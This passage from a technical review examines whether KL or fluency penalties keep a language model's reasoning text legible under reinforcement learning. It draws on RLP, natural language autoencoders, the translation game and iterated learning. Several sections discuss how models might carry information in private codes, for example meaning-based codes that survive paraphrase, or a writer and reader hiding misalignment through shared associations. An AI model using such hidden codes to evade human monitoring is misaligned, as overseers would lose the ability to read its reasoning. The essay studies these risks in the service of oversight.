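RLP also improves benchmark scores. The main run trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on 1 billion tokens of text and raised its average score from 30.32% to 36.03%. Ordinary pretraining on the same text reached only 30.85%. After identical further training, the RLP model still led, 42.51% to 39.90%. RLP also raised the average of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 60.66% to 65.00%.

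RLP rewards only one token per document, so the main run rewarded far fewer than a billion predictions. Shorter runs of 200 updates used 170 million tokens of text and rewarded about 100,000 predictions. At that rate, the main run would have rewarded roughly 600,000.

### The test of the KL penalty

Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried two KL weights (β) on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The overall average was 42.17% with no penalty, 41.35% at β = 0.0001 and 41.44% at β = 0.001. The penalty also increased memory use and the time per step, though they do not say by how much. They therefore kept β at zero.

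This average covers a different mix of tests from the main result, and the untrained model scores 34.03% on it. Training raised that score by 8.1 points without a penalty and by 7.3 or 7.4 points with one, about nine-tenths as much.

The remaining tenth may not be a real effect. The team averaged several sets of answers from each trained model, which reduces the noise in testing, but reported no repeated training runs with different random seeds. Two runs with identical settings can score differently, and the paper gives no direct estimate of how much.

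Another experiment accidentally gives an estimate of the noise between runs. The team varied how quickly the slow copy followed the network. Across four settings, the overall average ranged from 38.82% to 39.54%, and the team took the highest score as support for its usual setting. But if the code follows the published formulas, the copy's speed cannot affect what the model learns, so this spread of 0.72 points is chance. The KL penalty appeared to lower scores by 0.73 and 0.82 points. Four runs give only a rough idea of the noise, but differences this small are weak evidence that the penalty does harm.

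The individual benchmarks provide some evidence that the penalty slightly reduces performance. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 77.12% to 75.86% and then 74.30% as the weight rose. Scores on three other tests also fell at each step, by smaller amounts. However, the model did best on one mathematics test at β = 0.001 and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, at β = 0.0001.

A bigger problem is that both weights are tiny. The larger is 0.001, a hundredth of the 0.1 used in Markovian training. At β = 0.001, a thought that is a thousand times less probable than another under the reference model needs only 0.007 nats of extra reward to become equally common. Raising the true token's probability from 25% to 25.2% would be enough. At β = 0.1, the thought would need 0.69 nats, which means doubling that probability. Even after unlimited training, the penalties in this test would do almost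 nothing to discourage a useful code.

So the test gives a good reason not to add a very weak KL penalty to improve benchmark scores. People who want legible thoughts need to know how much a stronger penalty hurts performance and whether it changes the wording, but the test measured neither.

### What is known about the thoughts

The appendix has some evidence on wording. The team read 50 randomly chosen thoughts and found them grammatical and relevant to the context. This check would have caught a collapse into gibberish, but the team gives no scoring rules and no comparison with thoughts from the untrained model or from the runs with a penalty.

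In its one printed example, a news story about a school ornament competition breaks off at "The four winning classes will". The model's thought is that the article "is outlining contest logistics" and that the next sentence will probably add a detail, such as what the winners receive. The thought ends with a reminder to keep the neutral tone of the news. It is readable, but most of it would fit any announcement of a competition. The prompt may partly explain the readable style, since it asks the model to think about what should come next.

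The team also reports that the model's perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, fell from 5.83 to 4.48 after training. Lower perplexity means the model predicts this human-written text better, but a model that reasoned in a private code could score just as well, because a useful code would also improve its predictions.

It would be more informative to track the perplexity of the thoughts under the starting model, or their KL divergence from it, during training. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report neither. They also do not test whether another model or a person could use the thoughts to predict the text. RLP shows that thoughts can look readable after a fairly short run with no penalty, but without these measurements it cannot show how far the thoughts had moved from the starting model or whether they would stay readable in a longer run.

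### What other methods do

Like RLP, VeriFree has no KL penalty. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), who present the method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, reward a thought by the plain probability of a reference answer. They leave out the penalty because recent studies suggest that it makes little difference, and because they then don't need to keep a reference model in memory. The studies they cite trained models on problems with checkable answers, so the results are again mainly evidence about accuracy.

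VeriFree has a different safeguard for meaning. Suppose a thought concludes that there are 7 apples, but the reference answer is 6. A method that uses the full supervised part of the gradient trains the network to answer 6 after reading 7. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this encourages poor reasoning. It would also train the network to depart from a thought's plain meaning when reading it. VeriFree multiplies the supervised part by the probability of the reference answer, so a thought that makes the right answer improbable contributes very little.

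In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep a KL penalty in their method, JEPO, with a weight (β) of 0.001. In early experiments, the penalty helped prevent the output format from breaking down and kept the policy from drifting too far when updates were noisy. When they varied β, models trained with a higher value earned more reward for a given divergence from the reference model, but a strong penalty kept models close to the reference and prevented larger gains.

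Their paper also contains a theoretical reason for a much higher weight. If the penalty covers only the thought and β = 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}[\log p(y \mid x, z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \;\le\; \log \sum_z \pi_0(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The right-hand side is the log-probability of the answer when the reference model writes the thoughts and the trained network reads them. Raising the left-hand side therefore guarantees a minimum level of performance with the original model's thoughts, which is close to what someone worried about private codes would want. But Tang and colleagues use a weight a thousand times smaller and apply it to the answer as well as the thought, so their training has no such guarantee. LaTRO, a 2024 method from Haolin Chen and colleagues, has a weight of 1 in the formula that Zhou and colleagues give for it.

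| Method or study | Reward | KL weight | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLP, Hatamizadeh and colleagues | Log-probability | 0 | No gain in accuracy; more memory and time |
| Reinforcement Pre-Training, Dong and colleagues | 1 if the prediction matches the text | 0 | Listed only as a setting |
| VeriFree, Zhou and colleagues | Probability | 0 | Little effect in other studies; saves memory |
| JEPO, Tang and colleagues | Log-probability | 0.001 | Protects the format; limits drift from noisy updates |
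| Comparison of rewards, Kwiatkowski and colleagues | Several, including both of the above likelihoods | 0.001 for short answers; 0 in the main runs on long ones | Follows the training of DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reinforcement Mid-Training, Tian and colleagues | 1 for an exact match, plus a reward for length | In the formula, with no value | None |
| Markovian training | Log-probability | 0.1 | Keeps thoughts close to the pretrained model's |

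The comparison by Kwiatkowski and colleagues also includes a reward that averages the probability of each token in the answer. Most of these penalty weights are zero or close to it, but researchers chose them mainly for reasons of accuracy, memory and stable training. Their popularity is therefore weak evidence about whether thoughts stay legible without a penalty.

An example that Tian and colleagues print gives some direct evidence that thoughts can stay readable without a KL penalty. Dong and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Pre-Training, has no such penalty. In the example, a model trained with it has to continue a sentence that ends "to exit the row is the". It writes 1,376 tokens of tedious but ordinary English, goes back and forth between "number", "same", "case" and other candidates, and wrongly settles on "same". Tian and colleagues' own model finds the right word, "probability",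 in 165 tokens. Its training included a KL term, but also a reward for keeping to a shrinking length limit, which could easily explain the shorter thought. However, Dong and colleagues' starting model had already learned to reason in readable text, and that may have kept its thoughts in English.

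## The case for a readable start with a penalty in support: natural language autoencoders

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model samples, so a model that starts with readable text may keep writing it for a while. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method based on this idea, by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They first train a language model on readable summaries, then reward it for informative text, with a KL penalty to keep it near its starting point. They credit the training on summaries with preventing the model from immediately switching to a private code.

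### Turning an activation into text and back

Each layer of a language model represents every token in the text it processes as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses two more copies of the model to put such a vector into words. The writer, or activation verbalizer, receives the vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs. The reader, or activation reconstructor, estimates the vector from those paragraphs alone.

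If $h$ is the vector and $\hat{h}(z)$ is the reader's estimate from the text $z$, the basic reward is

$$r(z) = -\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

The reader trains at the same time, by supervised learning on the writer's text, so the two can develop shared habits, as the policy and reader that came to share "gdnr" did.

An NLA's text describes a vector that already exists, whereas a thought comes before a prediction. The incentive problem is the same, though. Suppose the estimate is the centre of a bell curve with a fixed spread σ. Then

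$$\log p(h \mid z) = -\frac{\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

so the reward is a predictive reward with a vector in place of the target text. English and gibberish earn the same if they lead to the same estimate. An NLA's writer even has a better opportunity to use a code, because it sees exactly what it has to convey. A policy that writes a thought has to guess what text is coming.

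### The warm start

An unmodified copy of the model produces nonsense when used as the writer, because it has never been trained on input with an activation vector in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a snippet of text that breaks off at a random point and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words. The writer learns to produce this summary from the vector at the snippet's last token, and the reader learns to produce the vector from the summary. Claude isn't given the vector, so its summaries are guesses about what the vector contains. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

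The measure of success is the share of variance explained, which is 0% if the reader does no better than always guessing the average vector and 100% if it rebuilds every vector exactly. The warm start typically gives 30% to 40%, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 60% and 80%. The summaries use short paragraphs with bold topic headings, and they keep this style throughout training.

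An independent version of the method suggests that the warm-up affects the content of the writer's later output as well as its style. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev warmed up his writer on about 50,000 examples, partly questions about a model's behaviour and partly exercises in predicting the tokens around a vector. After reinforcement learning, the writer mostly produced guesses about the surrounding text instead of descriptions of the vector. Chalnev suspects that training reinforces whatever the writer does at the start, because the reader learns to rebuild vectors from that kind of text. The two projects differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

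### The penalty and its weight

The KL penalty in Anthropic's method is $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})$, where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the writer after the warm start. This reference model receives the same activation vector as the writer, so it can assign high probability to specific details that the vector supports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the penalty preserves fluency through training, but they don't give a value for β in their description of the method.

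Two independent reproductions report the weight β they gave the KL penalty. One of them, *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* by ceselder, used β = 0.01 and raised the variance explained from 53% to about 78%. More than half of the gain came in the first ten updates, which seems too soon for the model to have developed an elaborate private language, though the results cover only reconstruction and not the quality of the writing.

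A β of 0.01 is hard to interpret because it can be a strong penalty or a negligible one, depending on how rewards are scaled. At this β, a text that is a thousand times less probable than another under the reference model needs 0.069 more reward to become equally common. That is more than half of the total rise in average reward in this run, which was about 0.11. However, standard GRPO divides rewards by their spread among the texts sampled for the same input. If that spread were 0.02, the division would multiply every difference in reward by 50. With the penalty in the loss, where it isn't divided, the less probable text would then need only 0.0014 more reward.

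The other reproduction is a small and weak source, but it shows a failure that a KL penalty does not prevent. AlexWortega's *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder* used a KL penalty with β = 0.05, and its writer collapsed onto fixed templates such as "Immediate semantic expectations" while the variance explained rose from 35% to 40%. Anthropic's prompt for the warm-start summaries includes that phrase in a list of features that Claude might mention. A writer trained on such summaries gives the phrase a high probability, so a penalty towards that writer does little to discourage repeating it.

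The texts must still have differed in some way that the reader could use, perhaps only in the words filling the template. If the reader had always received the same text, it could have done no better than predict the average vector, which would explain 0% of the variance. AlexWortega's explanation, that the reader memorised the template, is therefore incomplete.

### What the garbled runs isolate

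The main evidence that the warm start matters comes from early experiments without it. In some of these runs, the text became garbled even though reconstruction improved. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to introduce the summaries.

The paper does not report whether the KL penalty was on in the garbled runs. Even if it was, those runs would not show that a penalty fails on its own. The published penalty pulls the writer towards its starting point, which without a warm start is a copy of the model that writes nonsense when given a vector. The penalty would therefore have discouraged the writer from moving away from nonsense. The runs show that the reconstruction reward does not produce English by itself, but they are little evidence about a penalty towards a readable reference.

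There is also no published run with the warm start but no penalty. The team says the penalty preserves fluency, which suggests that they saw worse text without it, but they give no figures. In Anthropic's design, the warm-started model is both the starting point for training and the model that the penalty keeps the writer close to. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train a warm-started writer with β = 0, and an untrained writer with a penalty towards some other readable model.

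Chalnev's KL penalty could be used in the second of these runs. His reference is the original Qwen3-8B, which scores the text without the vector or the prompt. This model would favour English even if the writer started out producing nonsense. He did not try this, since his writer also had a warm-up.

The drawback of a reference model that does not see the vector is that it assigns low probability to many accurate details. When a story had Alice giving apples to Bob, Chalnev's writer described Sarah giving away marbles. Penalizing improbable details could contribute to such swaps, but Anthropic's writers also invent details, even though their reference model does see the vector. Chalnev also allows only 128 tokens of text per vector, which loses a lot of information regardless of the penalty.

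The garbled runs are also an unusual case. A language model that writes a thought in the middle of a detective story receives ordinary text and already responds in English, so it has much of what the warm start must supply. RLP produced readable thoughts without a KL penalty, which fits the view that a readable start is enough for a short run but doesn't show what happens in a long one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think their writers would probably start using hidden codes under enough optimisation, although they have not seen this happen. Reconstruction improves roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the total number of steps by the same factor.

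### Rewriting the text without changing its meaning

If information is hidden in the writer's exact wording, a paraphrase should destroy it. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled each text's bullet points, paraphrased it or translated it into French before the reader received it. Each change caused only a small drop in the variance explained, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against codes that depend on word order, punctuation or the choice between synonyms.

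Another experiment tested whether the reader responds to the ordinary meaning of words. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's text suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They gave both versions to the reader and added the difference between its two estimates to the model's activations. When this change was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, but it probably would not have worked at all if "rabbit" had become an arbitrary code word.

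Neither test rules out a code that relies on meaning rather than wording. The writer might mention a particular king whenever a text has some unrelated property, and that mention would survive both paraphrase and translation. Two other rewrites did substantially reduce the variance explained. One removed contradictory claims to make the text coherent, and the other compressed it to two or three sentences. The researchers consider this drop unsurprising because both rewrites remove information. The gap between the original and rewritten texts in variance explained may also have grown late in training.

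That is a fair reading of the summaries, but the coherence rewrite is more troubling. A person would probably dismiss a contradiction as a mistake, yet the reader seems to have gotten information from it. This may be innocent, since "a story about a king" and "a story about a general" cannot both be right but together suggest a historical text. Even so, a person could easily miss that information.

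### Writing quality and the logarithm

Although the texts stay fluent, an automated grader found that their quality declines steadily during training. The KL penalty evidently does not prevent this.

Removing a logarithm from the reward may improve the writing. Anthropic's main runs reward the negative logarithm of the reconstruction error instead of the negative error itself. The team added the logarithm because a few vectors in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, were far longer than the rest and produced enormous errors. They now scale all vectors to the same length, so that reason no longer applies. In informal experiments, removing the logarithm slowed training and slightly lowered one set of test scores, but writing quality and coherence were substantially higher when reconstruction was equally accurate.

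The paper does not explain why removing the logarithm slowed training and improved the writing, but the strength of the KL penalty may be part of the reason. With vectors of length one, a pair that explains 70% of the variance has an average squared error of at most 0.3. Near an error of 0.3, a small improvement raises the reward about 3.3 times as much with the logarithm as without it. If the team left β unchanged when they removed the logarithm, the penalty became correspondingly stronger relative to the reward, and one would expect a stronger penalty to have both effects. This explanation would fail if the training software rescaled the rewards for each vector, as standard GRPO does, because the rescaling would cancel most of the difference.

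Some later work has dropped the logarithm. The baseline in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) follows Anthropic's recipe on Qwen3-8B but uses the negative squared error as its reward.

### False details in fluent text

Fluent text can also be false. For the couplet about the rabbit, the NLA's text included a quotation about "wearing my white jacket" that was not in the input. For a passage on Korean historical records, it included the name of a source that the passage did not mention. General claims are more reliable. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about finer details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends reading the texts for their themes and checking the findings by other methods.

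Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though such claims take up space. When they deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one. But losing a false claim related to the subject hurt more than losing an unrelated false one, so some false claims were evidently useful for reconstruction.

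Other groups have found a less favourable trend. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the recipe on three open models and found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved, as did defects in the writing. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) gives a possible reason. It measures how much reconstruction suffers when one claim is replaced with another, and describes cases in which the reader depends on the wording of a false claim, so the claim can work as a label even though it is false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws this distinction between identifying and explaining in its title.

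Chalnev's reader picked the right vector out of 1,000 from its description 95.7% of the time. But choosing among 1,000 options takes only about 10 bits (6.9 nats) of information, which a rough topic and a few nearby words could supply.

The most direct test of the warm start replaced its summaries with false ones. Later researchers used Anthropic's released code to train two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from ordinary summaries by Claude and the other from summaries in which Claude had been told to make every statement false. After reinforcement learning, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%. But a Claude model that checked their claims rated only 7.6% of the first NLA's as plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning, and 0.7% of the second's, up from 0.08%.

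So the warm start had a lasting effect on what the texts claimed, and the reward barely corrected it. This is partly because Claude usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly even when told to lie. In a side experiment, an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which deals with the last token, still explained 67% of the variance, so the rest of the text could be nearly all false without losing much reward.

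The same researchers found that training does remove useless material. They added a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed to every summary, and the writer learned to append it every time. The sentence vanished within 100 updates of reinforcement learning. It had used up part of a 150-token limit without giving the reader any information about the vector, because it never varied. If the released code applies the KL penalty as the paper describes it, the penalty favoured keeping the sentence, but the reward easily outweighed it. A habit from the warm start seems to last only if it helps reconstruction or does little to hurt it.

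These experiments used one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own setup. Descriptions from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 contain far more true claims, although it explains only 61% of the variance in that model's vectors. The percentages are not directly comparable, because each depends on how much the model's vectors vary, but good reconstruction does not require true descriptions.

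### A writer and reader from the same model

The writer, the reader and the model under study all begin as copies of one network. They share associations that people don't, so the reader might connect an ordinary adjective with something no human would. If the original model were misaligned, the writer and reader might use such associations to hide the misalignment. Chalnev raises a related problem. His reader is a version of the model that produced the vector, so the writer can score well by guessing the original text and letting the reader process it again. He suggests trying a different kind of reader.

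The rewrite test partly addresses this concern. Paraphrasing had little effect, so the shared associations cannot depend much on exact wording. One proposal would add paraphrasing to training. Unrelated models would reword every text before the reader received it, so the writer would gain nothing from signals that the rewording destroyed. This would not remove codes that rely on meaning rather than wording. It could also train the writer to use such codes instead, and the paraphrase test would then no longer detect the problem.

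A more direct check is to give the text to a model that did not train with the writer. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* had an independent reader make predictions from either the right description or one for a different vector. Reconstruction training increased the advantage of the right description, even as false claims became more common. The writer therefore learned to convey at least some information in language that an outside model could use.

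## The case for checking meaning as well as fluency: the translation game

If an outside model can use a text, the words probably still carry something like their ordinary meaning. A good fluency score doesn't show this. Lee and colleagues give the example of a speaker that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion". If the message only has to be good English, the speaker could send "democracy is a political system", as long as the listener has learned what that sentence stands for.

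Their 2019 experiment used tiny networks by current standards, but it measured drift unusually cleanly because they had a human-written reference for every message.

### How the game works

One agent translates a French sentence into English, and a second translates the English into German without seeing the French. Each agent first learned its half of the task from translated talks. Lee and colleagues then trained the two together on Multi30k, a set of 30,000 pictures with captions in several languages. They used the French and German captions for training and the English ones only for testing.

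The first agent's reward is

$$R(z) = \log p(y \mid z) + \lambda \log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(z)$$

where $z$ is the English message, $y$ is the correct German caption and $p_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is a language model trained on English text. This is a predictive reward with a perplexity penalty. The message is the thought, the German caption is the target text and the second agent is the reader, which keeps learning from the messages it receives.

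The language model scores the message without the French sentence as input, so the score measures whether the message is plausible English, but not whether it is a plausible translation. The objective also includes a separately weighted entropy bonus, which keeps the first agent exploring.

Lee and colleagues had to cap each message at the length of the French sentence, because the agent had no incentive to stop and tended to repeat one token. They also tried giving the language-model reward after each word, but performance got worse. They suspect that the frequent small rewards interfered with learning from the translation reward, which arrives only at the end.

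They scored both languages with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The German score shows how well the pair translates, and the English score shows how far the messages have drifted.

### What each term restored

The table gives the main results. Those for joint training are averages over three runs.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
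|---|---|---|
| None after the separate lessons | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, predictive reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With image term | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With language model trained on Wikipedia | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With language model trained on COCO picture captions | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Wikipedia language model and image term | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| COCO language model and image term | 26.24 | 27.86 |

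With the predictive reward alone, the German improved by 8 points and the English got worse by 15. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the first agent wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times. The second agent still produced the German word for "man". Training only the second agent achieved about three-quarters of the improvement in German, so most of it didn't need this drift in the English.

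Adding the language-model term brought the English score back to between 21.63 and 25.05, depending on what text the language model was trained on. The German score also rose, to about 27, although the penalty might have been expected to hinder that task. The penalty presumably helped because the second agent had first learned to read ordinary English.

The image term comes from a separate, pretrained model that matches captions to pictures. It raises the reward when the English message fits the picture that the French caption describes. Together with the language-model term, it raised the English score to between 23.65 and 26.24. On its own it helped the English little, presumably because the matching model can recognise a man and a table even in a jumble of words.

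Adding the image term improved the English by 1.1 to 2.0 points for each of the four language models tested. Each difference was statistically significant in a test on individual sentences. But the test used only one run of each kind, and the standard deviation between runs was often more than a point.

The choice of language model made a bigger difference. Replacing the Wikipedia model with the COCO one raised the English score by 3.4 points without any image term, so part of the apparent loss of meaning came from a reference model that was poorly matched to the subject. But the image term still added 1.1 points when the language model was trained on Flickr30k, the same caption collection used to train the image model, so the mismatch doesn't explain all of the loss.

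### Grammar returned, but content mostly did not

Better evidence for the image term comes from a count of individual words. Lee and colleagues checked how often a message contained a word that appeared in the human English version, sorted by part of speech:

| Part of speech | Reward only | With language model | With language model and image term |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To" | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| Determiners, such as "the" | 57% | 72% | 74% |
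| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |

The language-model term restored the small grammatical words, barely changed nouns and verbs, and made the agent drop adjectives. In the example about the old man, the language-model term produced readable English but lost the colour of his jacket, which the image term brought back. A language model that isn't given the French assigns "black" a low probability, so the adjective only adds to the penalty.

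A fluency score would have ranked these systems wrongly. The language model gave slightly higher probability to messages from agents trained without the image term, even though those messages were further from the correct English.

The language-model term also shrank the vocabulary, as expected from a reward for probable tokens. On the Multi30k development set, human captions contain 3,046 different tokens, and the agent used 2,867 before joint training. With the reward alone it used 3,197, though it repeated itself more within each message. Adding the language-model term reduced the count to 2,438, and adding the image term as well raised it only to 2,550. The agent trained with the language-model term especially overused quotation marks, ending some messages with a few stray ones. These marks are common in the text that language models learn from but rare in captions.

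### "Punk" for "child"

One pair of agents translated a French caption about a child sitting on a rock into English as "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", yet the German output was correct and had the word for "child". The first agent wrote "punk" for 15 of the 35 development-set captions whose human English version contains "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so the agents must have settled on the new meaning during joint training.

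That pair had no fluency penalty. Lee and colleagues saw similar swaps "to a lesser extent" with the language-model term and none with the image term. They don't give counts for either, so we can't tell from this experiment how much rarer the penalty made them.

Some swaps would survive because they still produce good English, such as "A punk sitting on a rock". If the language model gives "child" ten times the probability of "punk" in that position, the swap adds 2.3 nats to the penalty before weighting. A reference model that was also given the French, such as the original French-to-English agent, would probably penalise the swap far more. The result is therefore a greater concern for reference models that don't see the context than for the KL penalties in most current methods, whose reference models do.

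Even with a penalty towards the agent's own starting point, messages can be fluent but inaccurate. In the picture game, Lazaridou and colleagues found that a KL term restored nearly all of the speaker's fluency, but people who read its messages chose the right picture only 69% of the time. They chose correctly 62% of the time without the KL term and 78% with a captioning model that had never been trained on the reward. Guessing would give 50%. In one fluent message, the speaker with the KL term wrongly placed Mike "on the tent".

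### Seeded iterated learning

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, keep the messages readable without scoring their fluency. They first copy the first agent. The copy, called the teacher, trains on the reward together with the reader for 4,000 updates and may drift. The teacher then translates a batch of French sentences, and the original agent, called the student, learns to imitate those translations for only 200 updates. The reader trains for 300 updates to adjust to the student's messages. The cycle then repeats with a copy of the improved student.

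The idea comes from research on how human languages evolve. A learner who gets little practice picks up regular patterns and misses oddities, so the brief imitation stage should filter out much of the teacher's drift. In most cycles, a language model did assign higher probability to the student's messages than to the teacher's. When the researchers stopped the cycles partway and continued with ordinary reward training, the English deteriorated sharply.

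In their version of the translation game, the German score rose from 15.68 to 28.29 while the English score stayed at 29.4. With ordinary reward training, the German score reached 27.11, but the English score fell to 14.5. Capping message length brought the English score back up to 23.41, which means that much of the measured drop came from rambling messages.

Seeded iterated learning also preserved meaning fairly well. An image model picked the right picture out of 20 for 21.7% of the messages, compared with 21.9% before joint training and 9.7% after ordinary reward training. But the method doesn't check meaning directly. If an agent always wrote "punk" for "child", a student could easily learn that pattern.

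The appendix to the paper by Lu and colleagues reports a small evaluation with 22 participants. When they could see the French, participants preferred the new method's English to that of ordinary reward training 88% of the time. They preferred it to the English the agent produced before joint training 60% of the time, but there were too few comparisons to rule out chance. Brandizzi's (2023) review of the field, *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, incorrectly states that nobody evaluated the method with people.

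The appendix also compares the two kinds of penalty. A KL penalty of weight 0.1 gave worse English and worse German than no penalty. Removing its entropy part, which leaves a perplexity penalty, raised both scores above those of ordinary reward training, though the English still drifted more than under seeded iterated learning. Lu and colleagues attribute the KL penalty's poor results to its entropy part, which they say encourages exploration.

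The choice of reference model may be equally responsible for the result. The reference model was trained on English captions without access to the French, so the KL penalty would be zero only if the agent ignored its input and wrote captions at random. A KL penalty towards the original translator would not have this problem, so the result is only weak evidence about penalties whose reference model has access to the context.

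The same team soon reported a weakness in its method. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that the agents wrote probable English but gave rather low probability to what human translators had written. A rival method, which mixes human translations into the reward training, did better on this measure, but its English collapsed suddenly after about 150,000 steps. Giving the human examples more weight only delayed the collapse. Using human examples while training the teacher avoided it and gave the best English score. The late collapse is a reason for caution about methods that have been shown to keep thoughts readable only in short runs.

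### What could replace the picture

A picture is a good check on a caption because it shows what the caption should describe, and the model that compares them isn't trained along with the agents. Thoughts about arbitrary web text have no picture to check them against.

An outside reader is the closest substitute. In the detective story, a frozen model that had never trained with the writer could read the thought and try to name the culprit. The writer would earn a reward only if this model did better with the thought than without it. A thought that used "punk" to mean "child" would fail this test. Odd strings might still pass, so the fluency penalty would remain useful.

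Lazaridou and colleagues tried something similar with a listener that had learned from human captions and then stayed fixed. How well this listener understood a message was a good guide to whether people would. When the speaker trained with the KL term was paired with this listener instead of one that learned alongside it, human accuracy rose from 69% to 75%, but for another speaker it fell from 71% to 68%. They collected about 400 human judgments per speaker, so differences of this size are close to what chance could produce.

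A second model could also check the thought against the text that came before it, for example by confirming that the story gives only the gardener a key. But a useful thought often goes beyond the text, such as a guess that the gardener is protecting someone. A checker that penalised every unsupported statement would discourage these guesses.

Another approach stops the reward from changing the writer's language at all. Lazaridou and colleagues froze a captioning model, had it write 20 captions for each picture, and trained a small added network to choose among them. People understood the chosen captions 78% to 86% of the time, depending on how the network chose, so the best version clearly beat the speaker with the KL term. Applied to thoughts, this method would rule out anything the frozen model is unlikely to write, including new ways of reasoning that the reward might otherwise teach.

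None of these checks is complete. A picture would not have exposed the private meaning of "Mike has a hat", because Mike did have a hat. A check for truth would also miss anything the writer signals by choosing which true statement to make.

### From small networks to current models

Each agent in the translation game had a single recurrent layer of 256 units, and both translated poorly at first. Before any reward training, Lu and colleagues' French-to-English agent rendered a climber in a harness as "a man named after a rock man". The agents also had to switch from talks to picture captions, so some of the change in their English may reflect weak models adapting to a new subject. A large model was trained on "child" in so many contexts that giving the word a new meaning would probably take much more training.

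So the 15-point fall is a poor guide to how fast a current model's thoughts would drift. But the incentive to drift doesn't depend on the model's size. Sullivan and Koller found signs of drift in modern language models when the reward required new behaviour. Changed meanings would also be harder to notice in a thought than in a translation. "Punk" stands out because a French caption has only a few good English versions, whereas a thought about a detective story has no correct wording to compare it with.

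Surface checks still fail on modern reasoning models. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model called M-Thinker that answered a mathematics question in Thai with an unreadable mixture of English and Chinese. An automatic language detector rated the answer as more than 99.9999% Thai. A perplexity penalty would probably have caught this mixture, since a language model would assign it a low probability. The penalty would be less likely to catch a fluent Thai answer in which a few words had changed meaning.

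## How much predictive gain the penalty costs

A penalty on the wording of thoughts lowers the highest predictive reward a policy can aim for. The loss depends on the penalty's weight and on which thoughts it discourages. In the detective story, most of the lost reward comes from code. In the most thorough experiments on long texts, much of the loss seems to come from keeping thoughts that weren't helping.

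### The reward-against-KL frontier

For each limit Δ on the KL divergence from the reference model, there is a highest expected reward that any policy can reach:

$$F(\Delta) = \max_{\pi:\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \le \Delta} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}[R(z)]$$

Researchers call this curve the frontier. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives a formula for the policy that reaches it, $\pi^* \propto \pi_0 e^{R/\beta}$, with β set so that the divergence just meets the limit. A KL penalty leads to the same policy. The paper also proves that any method with a comparable trade-off must produce a policy close to this one.

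The weight β is the slope of the frontier at the point where the penalised policy settles. Suppose a small extra divergence δ would raise the reward by $s\delta$ nats, and so change the penalised objective by $(s - \beta)\delta$. If $s$ were above β, the policy would do better by moving further from the reference model, and if $s$ were below β, by moving back. At the optimum, $s$ therefore equals β, and reward rises by β nats per nat of divergence.

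For the three thoughts in the detective story, the frontier looks like this:

| β | KL (nats) | Expected reward (nats) | Part of the reward from the coded thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 increases reward by about two-thirds of a nat for each additional nat of divergence. That ratio lies between the two values of β, as it should.

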